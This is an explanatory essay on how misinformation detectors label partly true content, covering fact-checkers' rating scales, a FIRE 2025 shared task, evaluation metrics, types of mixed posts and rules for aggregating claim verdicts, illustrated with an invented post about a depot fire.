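# Binary and multi-class labels in misinformation detection, and the problem of partly true content

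## What a misinformation detector decides, and where its labels come from

A misinformation detector is a program that labels a piece of text, usually a news article or social-media post. Most detectors use two labels, such as "true" and "false" or "misinformation" and "not misinformation". Researchers build detectors because human fact-checkers cannot keep up with the number of claims, and often train them on verdicts that fact-checkers have already published. Many fact-checkers use more than two verdicts, however, and PolitiFact, an American site that rates political statements, uses six. Anyone who uses such verdicts to train a two-label detector has to decide how to handle the intermediate ones, and that choice affects both what the detector learns and how well it appears to perform.

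Suppose a post says, "Big fire at the Northgate depot last night, 14 people in hospital. The council should be ashamed." The fire happened, but the hospital admitted nine people, not 14, and whether the council should be ashamed is a matter of opinion. It is unclear whether the post as a whole should be labelled true or false.

Researchers have written opposite rules for labeling partly true content. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of systems that correct posts, used the AI search service Perplexity to judge each post by its central claim alone. Loose wording, rounded figures and missing context did not count against a post if that claim held. If the fire is the central claim, the Northgate post probably passes as true, though the same instructions also asked for a second verdict, with "mixed" among the options. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025)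 sorted 500 common verdicts from fact-checkers by hand into true and false, and put "mixture" under false because a statement with both true and false elements is inaccurate overall. By that rule the post is false. Critics of binary labels, including La Barbera, Milanese and colleagues in *Beyond Binary Classification*, think the mistake is asking for one of two answers at all.

La Barbera and colleagues use "misinformation" for false, misleading or harmful information, whatever the intent behind it, and "disinformation" for deliberate deception. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the author of the Northgate post misheard the figure or inflated it. In *The Future of Misinformation Detection*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2019) list a common definition that restricts misinformation to what people spread unintentionally, but their own working definition covers anything "ultimately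 verified as false or inaccurate", deliberate or not. The broad sense suits detection better because the text of a post rarely shows what its author knew.

### Learning from labelled examples

A supervised detector learns from examples that already carry a label, by convention 1 for misinformation and 0 for everything else. Wang, Zhang and Tan, in *Misinformation Detection in Social Media Texts and LLM Generated Text*, set out one of the simplest versions, logistic regression. The program first turns a post into a list of numbers $x$, for instance counts of the words in it. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

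$$z = w^{T}x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The output $p$ is the model's probability that the post belongs to class 1. If $p$ reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the program labels the post misinformation.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all the examples, and repeats this many times. The loss for each example is $-\ln p$ if the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is 0. If the program gives a misinformation post a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, but if it gives the post 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Larger neural networks replace the single weighted sum with many layers of computation, but they usually still produce a probability and compute a loss by comparing it with the label.

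The model learns which wordings tend to go with a 1 from the text and the label alone, without any check against the facts. The value $p$ does not measure how true a post is. A value of 0.5 for the Northgate post would mean, at best, that about half of similar posts are labeled 1, not that the post is half true.

Guo and colleagues define the task in its standard form. A story $s$ comes with a set of posts, a set of users, and a record of who posted, shared or commented on what and when. The detector is a function $\mathcal{F}$, with $\mathcal{F}(s) \in \{0,1\}$, that returns 1 if the story is misinformation and 0 for anything else.

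"Anything else" has to cover a lot here: accurate reports, opinions, jokes, questions, and whatever mixed content the labellers decided to let through.

### The FIRE 2025 task

Researchers still use the binary formulation. The Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation (FIRE) runs shared tasks, competitions in which teams train on the same data and submit predictions for test items whose labels they have not seen. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Prompt Recovery for Misinformation Detection*, by Shahi, Hegde and colleagues, describes a 2025 task in which teams had to sort tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian war into misinformation and non-misinformation. The training set held 364 misinformation tweets and 34,174 non-misinformation tweets, and the test set held 414 and 2,000, respectively.

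The training data and their misinformation labels derive from *Too Little, Too Late*, for which Shahi and Mejova (2025) gathered 7,702 articles about the war from 52 fact-checking sites. They then applied a procedure from *AMUSED* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2020), in which software finds the links to social-media posts in a fact-checking article, downloads those posts, and gives each one the article's verdict. A person then checks that the linked tweet is the one the article debunks, not someone else's tweet correcting it. Shahi and Mejova reduced the sites' verdicts to four (false, partially false, true and other), kept the tweets in the first two groups, and labelled them all misinformation. Removing duplicates left 575 tweets.

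So label 1 in this line of work already contains a partly true class, which may be broad. *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020) uses the same four names, and its "partially false" class includes verdicts of "misleading", "miscaptioned" and even "mostly true". If the war tweets went through the same mapping, a claim that a fact-checker had called mostly true could have entered the training data as misinformation, with the same label as a fabricated atrocity.

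The organisers did not object to finer labels in general. Another task at the same event used four labels for errors in machine-written news summaries: misrepresentation, wrong quantities, false attribution and fabrication.

### Claims, posts, articles and sources

In the FIRE data, a verdict on a claim became the label of a post, which is a different unit. A claim is a single statement that can be checked against evidence. A post is the whole item that someone publishes, and the Northgate post contains two claims (there was a fire, and 14 people are in hospital) and one opinion. An article usually contains many more claims than a post. A source is the outlet or account that publishes, and a "story", as Guo and colleagues define it, consists of many posts about one matter.

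Shahi and Mejova's review of datasets on the war in Ukraine shows that each unit has its own difficulty. Some researchers start from claims and search for tweets that match them; one group collected 83 claims and 2,359 tweets. But a claim's truth value can change after the data are collected. The claim that NATO members had supplied Ukraine with certain weapons was false at one date and true at a later one. Other researchers label by source, so that every tweet linking to a low-credibility news site counts as misinformation. This takes little effort and produces large datasets, but nobody has checked the individual tweets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate news.

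Using fact-checkers' verdicts on individual posts largely avoids both problems, but it yields only a few hundred examples, all of them posts that a fact-checker considered worth checking. A verdict may also address only one claim in a post. If a fact-checker looked only at the hospital figure in the Northgate post and rated it false, the label would apply to the whole text, including the part about the fire.

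### The fact-checkers' scales

PolitiFact calls its scale the Truth-O-Meter. PolitiFact's *About the Texas Truth-O-Meter* says the site uses a scale because "truth is not black and white", especially in politics. The table paraphrases PolitiFact's definitions of the six ratings.

| Rating | The statement is one that |
|---|---|
| True | is accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | is accurate but calls for some clarification or further detail |
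| Half True | is accurate in part, but omits details that matter or strips away context |
| Mostly False | has some truth in it, but passes over critical facts and so gives the wrong impression |
| False | is not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | is not accurate and makes a ridiculous claim |

In 2011 PolitiFact still called the fourth rating Barely True, with the same definition. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) notes that the six ratings form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Much of the scale also concerns omission, so a statement that contains nothing false can still be rated Half True if it leaves out enough.

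Snopes, another American fact-checking site, has a longer and less orderly list. Its editors explain in Snopes' *Fact Check Ratings* that a one-word assessment of a nuanced topic can itself mislead, so they draw on a broader range than true and false. *FakeCovid* (2020), a dataset of fact-checks about COVID-19, paraphrases the main ratings:

- **True:** the statement is demonstrably true and lacks no significant detail.
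- **Mostly True:** the primary elements are true, but there are minor errors or gaps.
- **Mixture:** the statement has significant true elements and significant false ones, such as exaggerations.
- **Mostly False:** the primary elements are false, though minor details are accurate.
- **False:** the statement is demonstrably false.
- **Outdated:** the statement rests on evidence that people once accepted and that has since proved wrong or irrelevant.
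- **Miscaptioned:** a genuine image or video comes with a false explanation.

Snopes also uses Unproven for claims with too little evidence behind them. *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) bases its label scheme on the Snopes ratings and broadens Mixture to include significant missing context, which brings it closer to PolitiFact's Half True. The Snopes ratings can't all be ordered from true to false, because Outdated and Miscaptioned describe a kind of fault rather than how false a claim is. Snopes would presumably rate the Northgate post Mostly True if the hospital figure is a minor detail, and Mixture if it is a significant one.

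Strictly, both sites would rate a claim rather than the whole post, and both pay close attention to the claim's exact wording. Opinions get no truth rating. Snopes' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that opinions are not falsifiable, so for an opinion piece the editors check only whether the supposed author wrote it. The sentence about the council would therefore have no verdict of its own and would go into the training data under the verdict on another claim.

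PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, concedes in Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that boiling a complex fact-check down to a rating such as Half True is subjective. To find out how subjective labels are, researchers give the same items to two annotators and compute Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator calls half the posts misinformation, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. On the Snopes-based scheme of 2022, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.61 with seven labels, and 0.77 after the team merged the labels into two.

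### How to read a detector's score

Suppose labellers called 10 of 100 posts misinformation. A detector flags eight posts, six of them correctly, so it misses four pieces of misinformation and raises two false alarms.

| Measure | What it gives | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all posts with the right label | 0.94 |
| Majority-class baseline | accuracy of always choosing the commoner label | 0.90 |
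| Precision | share of flagged posts that are misinformation | 0.75 |
| Recall | share of misinformation that the detector flags | 0.60 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$ | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | plain average of the F1 scores of all classes | 0.82 |

If a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.90, a detector with 0.94 is only slightly better. The imbalance is more extreme in the FIRE data. In *Detecting 2022 Russo–Ukrainian Conflict Misinformation Using a Hybrid Transformer Approach*, Priyanshu reports a ratio of 94 to 1 in the training set and rejects accuracy for this reason, since always answering "not misinformation" is right 98.9% of the time there. On the test set, the same answer is right 82.8% of the time.

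The FIRE organisers ranked teams by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. A detector that never flags a tweet has an F1 of 0 on misinformation and 0.91 on the rest. Because the rest makes up most of the test set, the detector's weighted F1 is about 0.75, higher than the 0.72 one team scored. Its macro-F1 is 0.45, which gives a fairer idea of its worth. For the task on summaries, Shahi and colleagues used macro-F1 to keep the largest class from dominating, and one Tamil entry there had an accuracy of 0.62 and a macro-F1 of 0.15.

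*Misinformation Detection in Russo-Ukrainian Conflict Tweets*, by Ehrhart, Troncy and colleagues, describes the winning entry in the tweet task, which had a weighted F1 of 0.91. Its precision on misinformation was 0.904 and its recall was 0.563, so it was right about nine times out of ten when it flagged a tweet, but it missed more than four in ten of the misinformation tweets. That gives an F1 of about 0.69 on misinformation, the class the detector is meant to find.

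Even this recall depended on extra training data; with the official training set alone, it was 0.308. The team then added 5,022 tweets spreading claims scored −1 on a scale from −1 (completely false) to +1 (completely true), and left out everything in between. The larger training set also produced more false alarms, which Ehrhart and colleagues found included strong political opinions and sarcasm. A detector like this might well flag the Northgate post, but quite possibly because of its remark about the council rather than the wrong number.

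## The ways a post can be partly true

The Northgate post is hard to label because it gives the wrong casualty figure and ends with an opinion. These problems are unrelated, so correcting the figure would still leave the difficulty of labeling the opinion.

Researchers sometimes exclude partly true items from their studies. In *FakeNewsLab*, Ruffo and Semeraro (2022) asked 7,298 volunteers to judge 20 Italian news items as true or false, and chose only items they thought could be divided that strictly. Even then, one of their ten false stories was hard to classify. They point out that fact-checkers also flag articles that cherry-pick verifiable facts or leave out an important detail. A live feed will contain all of these kinds of items, and a detector running on it will have to process them.

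A post can be partly true in at least seven ways, and it can combine several of them. The examples below are variations on the invented fire, with the facts in brackets.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several claims | The post contains at least one true claim and at least one false one | "The depot burned last night and the school next door has shut." (The school is open.) |
| Near miss | One claim gets the event right and a detail of it wrong | "14 people are in hospital after the fire." (Nine are.) |
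| Misleading omission | Every claim is accurate as worded, but the post leaves out context without which readers will probably conclude something false | "The council closed the Northgate fire station last year." (It opened a bigger one across the road the same day.) |
| News with opinion | An accurate claim stands beside a judgement that evidence cannot prove or refute | "The depot burned last night. The council should be ashamed." |
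| Reported falsehood | The post accurately reports what somebody said, and what they said is false | "Councillor: 14 in hospital after fire." (The councillor did say so.) |
| False pairing | A genuine image or article appears under a caption or headline that misdescribes it | A real photograph of another warehouse fire, with the caption "Northgate last night" |
| Unverified claim | The claim is true or false, but the evidence does not yet settle which | "Somebody started the Northgate fire on purpose." (Investigators are still looking for the cause.) |

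Whether two labels are enough depends partly on which two are used. An opinion fits neither "true" nor "false", but it can be labeled "not misinformation", because that label covers everything that isn't misinformation.

### Several claims and near misses

If a post contains a true claim and a false one, labelling the whole post "true" or "false" misdescribes one of them. Each claim fits one of the two labels on its own, so the problem comes from giving both claims a single label. A labeller can label each claim separately or adopt a rule for choosing one label for the whole post.

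According to *how fact checking works* by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, independent fact-checkers outside the United States choose among six ratings: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defines a post as Partly False if it mixes true and false key claims and the false ones do not predominate. A list of ten claims with three false ones would presumably qualify, though the definition sets no numerical threshold.

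Splitting a post into separate claims doesn't help with "14 people are in hospital", which is already a single claim. It is strictly false, but people tolerate a good deal of imprecision in figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* calls this loose use and gives the example of dinner "at six o'clock". Nobody can fairly complain if dinner arrives at 6:01, but a minute would be far too large an error in reporting when an Olympic swimmer touched the wall. How much imprecision is acceptable depends on what the information is for, which an annotator can't tell from the wording. Saying 14 instead of nine may not matter to someone who wants to know whether there was a serious fire, but it matters a lot to a relative of one of the workers.

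Two labels work for near misses once someone has set a tolerance, but they then give "14 in hospital" and "400 in hospital" the same label, so an ordinal scale suits near misses better. Adding a single middle class doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Facebook's content verification efforts still insufficient to fight false news*, Tom Phillips, editor of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, complained that Facebook's old "mixture" rating was too broad. His team did not want to call a figure true when it was only roughly right, but "mixture" often described the case badly too.

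### Opinions, quotations and borrowed pictures

In principle, an opinion beside accurate news does not affect the label, which depends only on the facts. Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* lists general opinion among the things fact-checkers need not pursue, as long as it does not spread false information. In practice, a detector processes the whole text, and an angry sentence can change the result, as strong political opinions did for the winning entry in the FIRE task. The post also changes category if the opinion rests on a false claim. Meta gives the example of someone who argues for a new policy from several key claims, one of them provably false, which is rated Partly False.

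The post "Councillor: 14 in hospital after fire" contains one claim inside another. The councillor did say it, but it is false that 14 people are in hospital. Either claim could be given a binary label, but annotators have to agree on which one they are labelling. Under Meta's rules, the rating depends on how the reporter treats the quotation. If a television host lets a guest's provably false assertion pass without comment, the broadcast counts as Missing Context. If the post about the fire added "hospital records show nine", it would be ordinary good reporting. This distinction is hard for a detector that learns from wording, because posts that spread, report and debunk a false claim share most of their words.

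A post that pairs an image with the wrong caption is false, though it can look partly true. *COVE* (2025), a paper on checking such images, defines an out-of-context image as one whose caption misrepresents it, for instance by giving the wrong date, location or event. One of its examples is a picture from Malta with a caption that places it in Indonesia. Every part of such a post may be genuine, but its single claim, that this picture shows that event, is false. Two labels are therefore enough if the annotator judges the image and caption together. Meta rates such posts False even when the photograph is authentic.

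*COVE* reports that out-of-context images made up more than 40% of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers verified in 2023, and *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes them as the largest category of visual misinformation. A program that processes only the typed text of a post is unlikely to detect them. It may not even receive the caption, because the false context is sometimes written inside the image. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation in images and other media, describes such images, which spread the false claim whenever someone shares them.

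### Claims that nobody can verify yet

The claim that someone set fire to the depot is already either true or false, but there isn't yet evidence to show which. Labelling it "half true" would be a mistake, because that would mean investigators had found it partly right. If the only labels are "true" and "false", the annotator has to guess, and may have to reverse the label a week later. "Not misinformation" is defensible if it means that nobody has shown the claim to be false, but the class then mixes confirmed reports with rumours.

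In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) analysed 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2025, and found too little evidence to judge 101 of them (4.6%). Fact-checkers tend to choose claims they can settle, so the share is probably higher in an ordinary feed, especially in the first hours after an event.

### What a speaker says and what a speaker implies

The sentence about the fire station needs a different explanation, because nothing in it is false. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker means beyond what they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers, "I have to work." She has implicated that she is not going, without saying so.

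Grice explained such inferences by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. They try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as is needed. A listener who expects this will also draw conclusions from what is left out. Grice gives the example of someone who writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only that the candidate's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. Since the writer must know more than that, the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

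Readers of the Northgate post will do much the same. The writer mentions, just after a fire, that the council closed the local fire station. Readers will assume the closure made a difference, because otherwise it would be irrelevant, and they will expect a helpful writer to have mentioned any replacement. So they will conclude that the depot had lost its fire protection.

That conclusion is entirely false, although the sentence that led to it is entirely true. A near miss becomes more accurate as the figure moves from 14 towards nine, but the sentence about the station is already fully accurate. The writer has to change the claim to correct a near miss, but can correct the omission by keeping the claim and adding "and opened a bigger one across the road", which removes the implication. Grice called this cancelling an implicature; Barb could have done it by adding that she might get away early.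 If an annotator puts the fire-station post in the middle of a scale from false to true, readers would look for an inaccuracy that isn't there. PolitiFact's Half True has this problem because it covers both partial accuracy and missing context.

Philosophers who write about lying make a similar distinction. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Traditionally, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made so that someone else will believe it. By that definition, Mary is not lying but paltering, which means trying to deceive with a true statement. Merely keeping quiet isn't lying either,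 because a lie requires a statement.

Some philosophers disagree and call any statement a lie if the speaker makes it in order to deceive, and a few writers include the deliberate withholding of information. The dispute is about what to call Mary's conduct. Either way, a label would need to record both that her statement is true and that the belief she is trying to create is false. "True" and "false" can record only one of these facts. "Misleading" and "not misleading" can handle the case, but they put the fire-station post in the same class as a made-up one.

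Annotators can't apply Grice's theory directly. An implicature is something the speaker means, and whoever wrote about the fire station may not have known about the new one. Yi avoids this problem by defining misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports. There is also no reliable procedure for working out what a sentence implies. "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same reasoning would also show that not *several* of them do, and hardly anyone means that. Annotators have to judge what readers will conclude, which varies from reader to reader.

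Rappler reported that Facebook added "missing context" as a rating separate from "partly false". Meta now defines missing context as content that implies a false claim without directly stating it. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, the company limits the distribution of partly false posts but generally only labels those with missing context.

Among the messages in Yi's dataset with an identifiable main fault, that fault was omission or selective presentation in 17.6%, unsupported inference in 24.8%, exaggeration in 22.8% and outright fabrication or alteration in about 16%. This suggests that fabrication is the main fault in only a minority of the messages fact-checkers examine. The figures do not show how common each fault is on social media, because the dataset covers only messages that fact-checkers chose to examine, and nearly half came from PolitiFact.

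### Three hard cases

"In my opinion, the owner burned the depot down" is phrased as an opinion, but it accuses someone of a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a libel case over a newspaper column that readers could take to mean that a school wrestling coach had committed perjury. Seven of the nine justices held that putting "in my opinion" before "Jones is a liar" does not remove the factual implication. According to Annenberg Classroom's summary, the Court distinguished pure opinion from opinion that implies a factual claim a plaintiff can prove false.

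The Court was deciding who can sue, but its test is also useful for annotators. They should treat an opinion as a claim if evidence could refute what it implies. By that test, the remark about the council is closer to a claim than it looked. People are normally ashamed of something they have done, so "should be ashamed" at least hints that the council was to blame for the fire.

A true statistic can suggest a false cause. Yi gives the example of a post that accurately reports how American poverty changed under Presidents Trump and Biden, but encourages readers to credit one president and blame the other. The post gives too little weight to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes of those years.

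Experiments show that people readily infer causes from statements of correlation. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave participants sentences about invented things, such as "Themaglin is associated with a higher risk of Pneuben", and asked which caused which. In 87% of answers to this type of sentence, participants said the first caused the second. They had to choose a direction, so a further experiment let 100 people answer that a third factor caused both. Most still chose the first as the cause when the sentence mentioned risk or probability. When it said only "is associated with", a majority chose the third factor, but 47% still said one caused the other.

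Such a post is a misleading omission if the suggested cause is false, because it leaves out the competing explanation. Meta's Missing Context rating covers it only if the causal effect is "verifiably false". Often nobody knows whether a policy reduced poverty, and then the implied claim is unverified. Yi's categories don't separate these cases cleanly, since a reader could file the poverty post under either omission or unsupported inference.

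Satire is false if read literally, but it isn't a false report. Someone who writes the satirical headline "Council to replace fire brigade with strongly worded letter" is like a driver who says "lovely weather" in a blizzard. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both say something without asserting it. If another user mistakes the joke for news and shares it in earnest, that user does assert it, and the second post is misinformation even though its text is the same. Binary labels are adequate for each post, but no label is adequate for the text alone, which is usually all that a detector has. Meta's separate Satire rating is for jokes that a reasonable user would not recognise immediately.

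### Detecting what a post leaves out

To catch a misleading omission, a detector needs something to compare the text with, because the missing information isn't in the text. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares news previews, the image and headline that appear when someone shares a link, with the full articles. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the article is largely about public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants. Many people never discover the difference, since research cited in the paper found that users share more than 75% of links without opening them.

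The researchers built their benchmark, MM-Misleading, from articles in an existing collection of reputable news. A language model wrote down what a reader would gather from the preview alone, and then from the whole article. It then judged whether the preview had left out something that changed the apparent nature of the event, its causes or its emotional tone. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the items independently, and the team kept only those on which the two models agreed. This produced 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, with 1,000 set aside for testing. Three people checked the test labels and found more than 94% of them correct. Their agreement was at least 0.81 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

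The binary labels work because they mark whether a preview misleads. Nearly every item would have had the same label if they had marked whether the preview was true. The table gives results for some of the models, all of which had access to the full article.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision on misleading previews | Recall on misleading previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
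| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on labels | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on labels and explanations | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

LLaVA never called a preview misleading, and the untrained 8B model missed more than half of the misleading ones. Training on explanations of what each preview had left out raised recall well above training on labels alone, with some loss of precision. Explanations helped even more with correcting headlines. When models received a correct explanation of the omission and could reword the headline freely, they removed the false impression in about 86% of cases. With only the label "misleading", they succeeded in 17%. This gap makes sense because the main fault in 67% of the misleading test items was missing background or conditions, and a model given only the label has to work out what is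 missing.

These scores probably overstate how well the models perform. Li and colleagues kept only the items on which two annotating models agreed, which removed many borderline cases. They also excluded previews that no new headline could fix, usually because the picture was the problem. That may be why the F1 on misleading previews stayed at 0.86 when they removed the images. Also, the missing context was always in the linked article, whereas the fire-station post has no link.

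Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, look for the context in other publications. Their detector, LCV, works in four steps:

1. It retrieves the three mainstream news articles from the previous seven days whose wording is closest to the item.
2. For every pair of a sentence and an article, the language model Llama 3.1 8B writes a short phrase naming a fact that is in the article and absent from the sentence, or a marker if it finds none.
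3. The program turns the sentences, articles and phrases into lists of numbers and joins them in a network, with each phrase attached to the link between its sentence and its article.
4. A neural network passes information along these links and produces a probability that the item is misinformation.

In one example, an item describes a violent crackdown on unarmed demonstrators. The retrieved reports add that only two officers were on duty and that the crowd had tried to storm government buildings.

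Li and colleagues tested LCV on two datasets, one in English from Twitter and fact-checking sites and one in Chinese from the social network Weibo. They compared it with models including BERT, an older language model that is given only the item, and OmiGraph, the detector from *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which infers the type of omission without writing out the missing fact.

| Detector | Macro-F1, English | Macro-F1, Chinese |
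|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| OmiGraph | 0.761 | 0.859 |
| LCV | 0.786 | 0.887 |
| LCV without the phrases | 0.757 | 0.860 |
| LCV without retrieved articles | 0.742 | 0.844 |

Without the phrases, LCV does about as well as OmiGraph, so its lead seems to come from writing out the missing facts. The lead is a little uncertain because the team copied OmiGraph's scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the model.

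More seriously, the experiment may not measure omission at all. Both datasets label items only as "real" or "misinformation", without marking which ones mislead by leaving something out. The English items average about 1.4 sentences, so any news article will contain many facts they omit, most of them harmlessly. The retrieved articles would also help with plain errors. For example, a report of nine people in hospital is just as useful against the claim that "14 people are in hospital". In the fire station example, LCV could supply the missing fact only if one of its three articles from the past week mentioned the new station.

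## The argument that two labels cannot describe a mixed post

Content on social media is usually neither absolutely true nor absolutely false, according to Alsmadi, Alazzam and Al-Ramahi (2021), in *An Ontological Analysis of Misinformation in Online Social Networks*, so it is unrealistic to make a detector choose between the two. Their paper surveys the terms that misinformation researchers use, and this argument takes up only a few sentences of it. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

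1. Users' posts often join a piece of news, which may be correct, to the users' own reflections.
2. Such a post is neither wholly true nor wholly false.
3. A binary label has to call it one or the other.
4. Multi-class labels are therefore more realistic.

For the last step they cite two papers from 2019, by Rasool and colleagues and by Kaliyar and colleagues.

The paper treats two kinds of mixed content as one. Its passage on binary labels describes posts that combine true news with misinformation, while its conclusion describes posts that combine news with "personal reflection or annotation". Step 2 is right about the first kind but doubtful for the second, because an opinion doesn't make the news beside it less true. The exception is a post whose opinion implies a false claim.

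So the argument is weakest for its most specific example, correct news with a user's comment attached. The rest of this discussion is mainly about posts that mix true content with false or misleading content.

### How common mixed posts are

Alsmadi and colleagues write that content is hard to judge as simply true or false "in most cases", but they give no measurement. Two groups have counted mixed posts, using very different samples.

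In September 2016, about six weeks before the American presidential election, BuzzFeed News rated every post that nine Facebook pages published over seven weekdays. Its reporters chose three large hyperpartisan pages on the right, three on the left, and three mainstream political news pages for comparison. The possible ratings were "mostly true", "mixture of true and false", "mostly false" and "no factual content".

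*Fact-check?* covers posts on X in January and February 2026. It uses a 10% random sample of replies in which a user asked Grok, X's AI assistant, a question such as "is this true". Excluding deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies left Grok's answers about 24,439 posts. The language model Claude sorted these answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

| Sample | Posts | Mixed | False or mostly false |
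|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing Facebook pages, 2016 | 666 | 25.4% | 12.3% |
| Left-wing Facebook pages, 2016 | 471 | 14.4% | 4.7% |
| Mainstream Facebook pages, 2016 | 1,145 | 0.7% | 0% |
| X posts that users asked Grok about, 2026 | 24,439 | 20.0% | 37.9% |

On the partisan pages, mixed posts outnumbered mostly false ones by more than two to one, but they were far from "most cases" there or in the other samples. However, about 60% of the videos in DariMis, a dataset of YouTube videos in Dari, are labelled partly true, though a video usually has room for many more claims than a post.

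Neither sample represents what ordinary users write. The Facebook pages belonged to publishers, and the reporters picked six of them because they were hyperpartisan. The X posts come from a broader range of accounts, but somebody had doubted every one of them, and people presumably ask about suspicious posts more often than about others. Mixed posts could make up well below 20% of a normal feed. They may make up a larger share of what people see than of what accounts publish, because accurate posts on the partisan pages tended to spread less. On Occupy Democrats, the largest page in the sample, mostly true posts had a median of 7,755 shares, compared with 13,330 for all other posts.

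The counts also depend on what the raters meant by "mixed". BuzzFeed News allowed small errors in posts it rated "mostly true". It also allowed a page to interpret events in its own way if it didn't misrepresent them, so correct news with commentary, the combination in step 1, counted as mostly true. The reporters also used "mixture" for stories based on unconfirmed information. Most of the eight mainstream posts rated "mixture" were unverified rather than partly true. They repeated a report that former president George H. W. Bush would vote for Hillary Clinton, which his spokesman would neither confirm nor deny.

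The 20% figure for X has similar problems. Claude's instructions defined the mixed category to include both non-committal answers and those in which Grok found a post partly right, and Claude chose the category more often than either of two people who checked a sample of its work. But an answer counted as "true" if Grok had only minor caveats, and as "false" if Grok mostly rejected the claim, which hides some mixed posts.

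So step 1 is true if it says "often", but not if it says "in most cases". Even when mixed posts make up only 20% of the sample, how they are labeled has a large effect on any total. A researcher with only two labels would find that 40% of the sample was true if all the mixed X posts were counted as false, and 60% if they were all counted as true.

### One post under four rules

Step 3 leaves open which of the two labels a mixed post would get. Suppose the Northgate post is a little longer:

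> There was a big fire at the Northgate depot last night. 14 people are in hospital. The council closed the Northgate fire station last year. The council should be ashamed.

The facts are as before, so the post contains a true report, a wrong figure, a misleading omission and an opinion.

To give the post one label, an annotator has to split it into claims, judge each one, and combine the verdicts with an aggregation rule. Suppose the annotator ignores the opinion and finds three claims. The claim about the fire is true, the one about the hospital is false, and the one about the station is accurate as worded but misleading. With only two labels, the annotator has to count the claim about the station as either true or false.

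| Aggregation rule | Station claim counted as true | Station claim counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Any false claim makes the post false | False | False |
| The main claim (the fire) decides | True | True |
| The post is true if more than half its claims are true | True (2 of 3) | False (1 of 3) |
| The post is true if at least 75% of its claims are true | False (67%) | False (33%) |

Three of these rules are really one rule with different cut points. If $v_i$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, a post with $n$ claims is true when

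$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \ge t$$

The strictest rule sets $t = 1$, the last rule sets $t = 0.75$, and the majority rule sets it just above one half. The annotator cannot work out from the post or the facts about Northgate which value to use.

The result also depends on how finely the annotator splits the text. The first sentence could count as three claims: there was a fire, it was at the depot, and it was last night. The post then has five claims, and if the one about the station counts as true, four of the five (80%) are true. The post now passes the 75% rule it failed before, although its text is the same. For the same reason, someone can get a false claim past such a rule by surrounding it with trivial true ones.

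Padding a post doesn't change its label under the main-claim rule, but somebody has to decide what the main claim is. A reader who thinks the post is mostly an attack on the council might take its main claim to be the implied one, that closing the station left the depot without protection. The post would then be labelled false under the same rule.

Researchers and companies use different rules. *Fact-check?* had Perplexity apply the main-claim rule, the 2025 study of open-source language models in effect used the strictest rule, and Meta's definition of Partly False resembles the majority rule.

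The BuzzFeed News rating guide has two rules that can conflict. Raters were to use "mixture" when a post had roughly equal amounts of false and accurate information, or when a false headline sat above a largely accurate story. They were to use "mostly false" when the central claim was false. One page linked to a story headlined "Australia Voted To Ban Muslims And Liberals Are Pissed". No such vote had taken place, but the story correctly reported an opinion poll. BuzzFeed News gives this post as an example of a mixture, but if the headline contains the central claim, the post also meets the definition of mostly false.

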